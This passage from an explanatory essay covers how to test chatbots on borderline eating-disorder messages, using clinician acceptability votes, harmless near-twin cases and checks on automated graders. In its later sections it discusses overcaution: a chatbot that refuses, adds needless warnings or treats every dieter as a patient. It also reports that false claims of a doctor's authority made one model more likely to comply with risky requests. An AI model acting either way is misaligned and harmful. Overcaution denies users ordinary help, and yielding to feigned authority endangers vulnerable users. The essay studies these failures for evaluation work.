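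Every percentage should appear with its counts, because papers don't all use the same denominator. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports a "critical miss rate" of 0.17% for an AI judge that passed 2 inaccurate answers out of 1,200 answers in total, including the accurate ones. The miss rate as defined here divides those 2 by the number of inaccurate answers alone. If only 20 of the 1,200 were inaccurate, it would be 10%.

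The second rule must also be able to give a different result. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* scored AI systems against a senior expert's labels and then against the majority of three other experts. The two sets of labels were identical in all 115 treated cases, so the scores couldn't change, as the paper acknowledges. The senior expert had also seen the other three's answers before deciding. In 45 of the cases, one of the three had disagreed with the other two. Scoring the AI systems separately on those 45 cases and on the 70 unanimous ones would have been a more demanding check.

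## Grading what a chatbot says in a borderline case

To calculate miss and false-alarm rates, a grader has to mark each reply as either flagging the case or not, but real replies vary more than that. Suppose a woman writes that she has lost 7% of her weight and wants a meal plan to lose a little more. A chatbot might ask how long the loss took, write the plan with a caution, tell her the loss is worrying and suggest seeing a doctor, or decline to discuss dieting.

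The hypothetical panel split five to four on whether a 7% weight loss is concerning, but its members could still agree on how the chatbot should reply. The clinician who worries at 4% or more wants to know how fast the woman lost the weight and how she feels about food. The clinician who starts to worry only at 12% probably expects reassuring answers, but may see no harm in asking. Both can accept a reply that asks these questions, because asking doesn't commit the chatbot to either view of the number. The questions also cover facts that the clinicians had to guess when they rated the case.

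### Three ways to score four replies

Suppose the nine clinicians read four candidate replies to the woman. Each clinician picks the best reply, then marks every reply they would accept.

| Reply | Chosen as best | Marked acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how long the loss took and how she feels about eating, before giving any plan | 2 | 8 |
| Gives a moderate plan with a caution about losing weight too fast | 4 | 5 |
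| Says the loss is worrying and suggests a doctor, with no plan | 3 | 6 |
| Declines to discuss weight loss | 0 | 1 |

The four clinicians who aren't worried by a 7% loss all chose the plan with a caution. Of the five who are worried, three chose the expression of concern and two chose the question.

If testers allow only one best answer, the plan with a caution counts as correct because it has the most first choices. This is the simplest design to automate, but it fails a chatbot for asking a question that eight of the nine clinicians accept and passes one for giving a plan that four of them reject.

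Testers can instead accept a set of answers, such as every reply that at least two thirds of the panel finds acceptable. The question and the expression of concern then pass, but the plan, which was the only correct answer under the first design, fails. If a simple majority is enough, the plan passes too. Testers should set this threshold in advance, as with the rule for labels.

The third design has no threshold and scores each reply by the share of clinicians who accept it, so the question gets 89%, the expression of concern 67%, the plan 56% and the refusal 11%. The average score over many cases is the chance that a randomly chosen clinician would accept the chatbot's reply. But the score counts all objections equally, so a reply that three clinicians find clumsy scores the same as one that three find dangerous. Testers should therefore ask anyone who rejects a reply whether it is merely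 poor or likely to do harm.

The acceptability votes seem the best main score for the borderline band because they keep the most information and don't depend on a single clinician. Evaluators can also report a pass rate for readers who want one.

### What a forced choice hides

Testers who collect only first choices can't work out the acceptable replies from them later. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They call a rating task *indeterminate* when an item may have more than one correct rating. In such tasks, they distinguish a *forced choice*, where the rater must pick one option, from a *response set*, where she picks every option she finds reasonable.

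A forced choice depends both on which options a rater finds reasonable and on how she picks among them. Suppose nine clinicians have to say whether a reply is acceptable. Three think only "yes" is defensible, three think only "no" is, and three could defend either answer. The vote is six to three in favour if the last three all tick "yes", and six to three against if they all tick "no". A panel with six firm supporters and three firm opponents would also vote six to three in favour, so nobody could use the votes alone to tell the two panels apart.

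Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, testers can recover the response sets from forced choices only when the form has an option for every combination, such as "either answer is reasonable". Using vote shares instead of the majority doesn't solve this problem. In the table above, the shares of first choices still rank the question third, though it is the reply that most clinicians accept.

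Guerdan and colleagues tested *automated graders*, language models that rate the output of other models. They had five commercial models rate online comments for toxicity and compared the results with human ratings. The human data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into a single answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same toxic-or-not decision as the human raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on only 6%. If 30% would have, the order reversed, with 55% for Sonnet and 84% for Mistral Small. Sonnet ranked first both times on the usual check, agreement with the majority of forced choices, even though in the second case it did about 34% worse than the best available grader.

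That 34% is hypothetical because nobody asked the human raters which answers they would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 30% is plausible because Sonnet's and Mistral Small's answers implied 32% and 44%. The other three models' answers implied between 4% and 11%.

The remedy costs little. Clinicians can mark every reply they would accept, and a yes-or-no form can include "either answer is reasonable". In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item on a form with these options was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings per item on a form without them, which would matter to testers who pay clinicians by the hour.

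### Needless alarm and the harmless twin

A sceptic could object that these scores reward caution. A chatbot that asked about weight history whenever anyone mentioned a diet would average 89% on cases like this one. A chatbot that always expressed concern would get 67%, which is higher than the score for a chatbot that helped with the plan. Training for these scores might produce a chatbot that treats every dieter as a patient.

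Some evidence suggests that excessive caution does harm. Winecoff and Klyman cite research on social media users whose posts about eating disorders were deleted under strict moderation. These users described losing a sense of community and autonomy, which can make recovery harder. Deleting someone's post is much harsher than expressing concern, so the research is only weak evidence of how an overly cautious chatbot might affect users.

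Testers can meet the objection by pairing each borderline case with a similar but harmless one. In the harmless version of the woman's case, she sends the same message but has lost 2% of her weight, which none of the nine clinicians found concerning. Suppose that for this version all nine accept the plan with a caution, five accept the question, and none accept concern or refusal. The table shows how five chatbots would do if a reply needs at least six votes to pass.

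| What the chatbot does | Votes at 7% | Votes at 2% | Passes both? | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the plan with a caution | 5 | 9 | No | 78% |
| Always asks | 8 | 5 | No | 72% |
| Always expresses concern | 6 | 0 | No | 33% |
| Always declines | 1 | 0 | No | 6% |
| Asks at 7%, gives the plan at 2% | 8 | 9 | Yes | 94% |

Only the chatbot that changes its reply with the number passes both cases. This result depends on the threshold, because the first two chatbots would also pass both cases if a simple majority were enough. Average acceptance separates them from the last chatbot without a threshold.

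A twin can also differ in a fact other than the number, such as whether the woman's doctor recommended the diet, but a user can easily fake some facts. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, found that false claims of professional authority made one model considerably more likely to comply with requests about eating disorders. If every harmless twin mentions a doctor, a chatbot can score well by treating anyone who mentions one as safe. Testers should therefore add a third case in which the user claims a doctor's approval but also says that she is terrified of regaining the weight.

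The near-twin also reveals unnecessary warnings, which the usual check for excessive caution misses. Developers often report how often a model refuses harmless requests. A chatbot that writes the meal plan after three paragraphs about eating disorders would not count as refusing, even though it may have alarmed someone for no reason.

### What happens after the question

A chatbot that asks the woman a question still has to decide what to do once she answers. If testers grade only a single reply, it can get full marks for asking and then write the same diet plan whatever she says.

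Testers can use the fuller versions of the 7% case as her answers. If she lost the weight in ten weeks and dreads regaining it, the chatbot's second reply should differ from the one it gives if she lost it over a year on her doctor's advice. The panel stayed divided on the version with the wedding. Another question about her history would add little there, so testers need a new round of acceptability votes.

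These answers also show whether the question was good. A question deserves little credit if it gets the same answer from a user whose case is worrying and one whose case is harmless. "How long did it take?" separates the first two versions, but "What is your target weight?" might not.

Clinicians in some fields may not want a chatbot to ask questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for replies to people with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Under those criteria, it is a fault for a chatbot to keep asking about what the user believes, because explaining a delusion may strengthen it. Someone with an eating disorder might likewise dwell on a question about calories, which is a reason to have eating-disorder clinicians vote on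 the exact wording.

### How current tests treat the middle

No current test of chatbots on eating disorders is designed around a panel's borderline band. The largest test is by Pucci and colleagues, who wrote 11,712 prompts by combining a *context*, what the user says about herself, with a *request*. Each half is either neutral or risky, with no category in between. "I want to eat well" is a neutral context, and "I have anorexia" is a risky one. Asking for something to eat today is a neutral request, and asking for a meal plan under a very low calorie limit is a risky one. The calorie limit is the closest thing to a reported number in the example prompts, so the test provides little evidence about weight loss or fasting.

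The models were Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They are small models from 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones. A clinician who co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the replies as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies among those that contained advice.

| Context and request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
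| Both neutral | 4.3% | 31.8% | 30.4% |
| Neutral context, risky request | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Risky context, neutral request | 91.3% | No advice given | 66.7% |
| Both risky | 68.2% | 0% | 90.0% |

Pucci and colleagues' summary says that up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests were unsafe, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. The 68.2% is for Qwen alone, on prompts that were risky in both halves, and may not be representative even of Qwen. An automatic rule classed 69.5% of all Qwen's replies to such prompts as full refusals, yet none of the 22 that the clinician rated was a full refusal. Either those 22 are an unusual sample or the rule misclassified advice as refusal. If the rule is right and refusals are safe, only about 21% of Qwen's replies to these prompts were unsafe.

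The figures for neutral prompts are the most relevant to the borderline band, since clinicians could easily disagree over an ordinary question about healthy eating. Only one rater graded the replies, so we can't tell whether a second clinician would also have found about 30% of Gemma's and Llama's replies unsafe. Pucci and colleagues also counted "food noise", their term for language that may feed intrusive thoughts about food. Their word lists include common foods and cooking methods, which are hard for a chatbot to avoid when someone asks what to eat.

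The clinician marked every full refusal safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Pucci and colleagues don't recommend refusing everything, and they report clinicians' advice that a reply should balance safety with empathy. But they sort replies only into no refusal, partial refusal and full refusal, with no separate category for a clarifying question.

mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) announced mPACT, a commercial set of psychologist-led tests that deals more directly with hidden signs of illness. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), its eating-disorder part checks whether a chatbot notices, interprets and responds to signs that users present as dieting, discipline or fitness. Six major models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (both since replaced by newer models), did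 worse on these signs than on suicide risk. GeekWire reported that the models mostly avoided harm but fell short of what a clinician would consider an adequate response. Testers who collect acceptability votes need to say whether "acceptable" means avoiding harm or responding adequately by a clinician's standard.

The company consults for the laboratories whose models it tests, and Axios gives neither scores for the eating-disorder part nor any measure of agreement among the clinicians. The missing agreement figure matters most here because clinicians disagree about many cases without clear symptoms, although the company's chief executive describes subtle signs of risk as "obvious to human clinicians". If half of clinicians would also have missed a sign, the chatbot's failure to notice it belongs in the borderline band.

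Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts single messages in its suicide and self-harm tests into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous groups. The ambiguous group includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. Anthropic's 4.5-generation models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of the clearly concerning messages and refused at most 0.075% of the benign ones. It gives no separate figure for the ambiguous group.

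Anthropic also tested longer conversations, graded partly on whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of these scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. These lower scores suggest that less obvious situations are harder to judge, but the conversations were also longer, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects. Both models are now out of date, and Anthropic lists Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub.

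Eating disorders have become more visible in Anthropic's system cards, which report a new model's test results. In a card from early 2026, Anthropic gave them their own section and included another on ambiguous requests. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic now evaluates disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm. It also reports that the model refused 0.06% of benign requests across all topics.

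For the later Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported very few refusals of benign requests but some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to its predecessor on user wellbeing, but said its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable when the aim is to reduce harm. None of these findings is a rate for ambiguous messages about food or weight, so they can't show how the models handle a 7% weight loss.

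### Checking an automated grader against a divided panel

Nine clinicians can't read every reply from every new model, so testers use an automated grader for most of them. They first check its grades against human grades on a sample, but this check can make the grader look better than it is.

Reese and colleagues collected 64 replies from four models to messages adapted from published descriptions of people with psychosis. Two raters judged every reply on seven yes-or-no criteria, with a kappa of 0.80, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Three language models graded the same replies, and their kappas with the raters' final answers were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56. The majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.74, no better than the best single grader.

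Agreement depended heavily on the criterion. The best grader matched the settled answers perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. On whether a reply embellished the delusion, the majority answer of the three graders reached an agreement of only 0.34. The second criterion is vaguer and closer to the judgment that borderline replies require.

The raters also discussed and settled their disagreements before the graders were compared with them. The comparison therefore didn't separate the replies that had divided the raters from the rest, and a tester of borderline cases needs that distinction most. A grader that differed from the settled answer on a disputed reply got the same penalty as one that missed an obvious fault. The two raters had no clinical training, so the check shows that a grader can apply written criteria much as they did, but not that it would agree with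 clinicians. Every message came from someone with psychosis, so the study didn't test whether the graders would notice a needlessly alarming reply to a healthy person.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) also claims strong agreement between its automated grader and people. But it uses simulated counselling conversations designed to provoke harmful replies, so the result is weak evidence of agreement on borderline replies.

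A grader that does well on easy replies can score high overall even if it is useless on the ones that divide the panel. Suppose the panel agrees on 80 of 100 sample replies and is divided on the other 20. The grader matches the panel's majority on 78 of the 80 but on only 10 of the 20, which is no better than chance. Its overall agreement is still 88%. If the panel and the grader each pass half the replies, kappa is 0.76, about the same as for the best grader in the psychosis study.

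Testers should therefore report the grader's agreement separately for settled and divided replies. Twenty divided replies are too few, since 10 matches out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval from 27% to 73%. With 50 matches out of 100, the interval would run from about 40% to 60%. On divided replies, testers should also compare the grader with individual clinicians' votes.

The direction of a grader's errors also matters, and agreement alone doesn't show it. Guerdan and colleagues recommend looking at how far a grader's overall pass rate differs from the human one. Suppose two graders each match the panel on 88 of 100 replies. One wrongly passes six and wrongly fails six, so it gets the chatbot's pass rate right. The other wrongly passes twelve and overstates the rate by 12 percentage points.

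Testers can also simplify the grader's job by having clinicians vote on which kinds of reply are acceptable in a case, so that the grader only has to identify the kind of reply. For the woman with the 7% loss, the grader would answer questions such as "Does the reply ask how long the loss took?" and "Does it give a meal plan?" The testers then look up the panel's votes for that kind of reply, so the score reflects the clinicians' disagreement without the grader having to resolve it.

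Earlier work on mental health gives this approach some support. Reese and colleagues describe a study by Moore and colleagues, who wrote a separate yes-or-no question for each test message. The two people who checked the automated grades reached a kappa of 0.96. Park and colleagues used broad criteria and a ten-point scale, and found very little agreement between graders and people. The studies also differed in other ways, so the narrower questions may not explain the whole gap.

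The approach works only if replies of the same kind are similar enough to grade together. "How long did that take?" can sound interested or accusing, and a chatbot can ask it and supply the diet plan in the same message. Clinicians should vote on several real replies of each kind. If eight accept one question about weight history and only three accept another, the category is too broad, and testers need to split it before the grader uses it.
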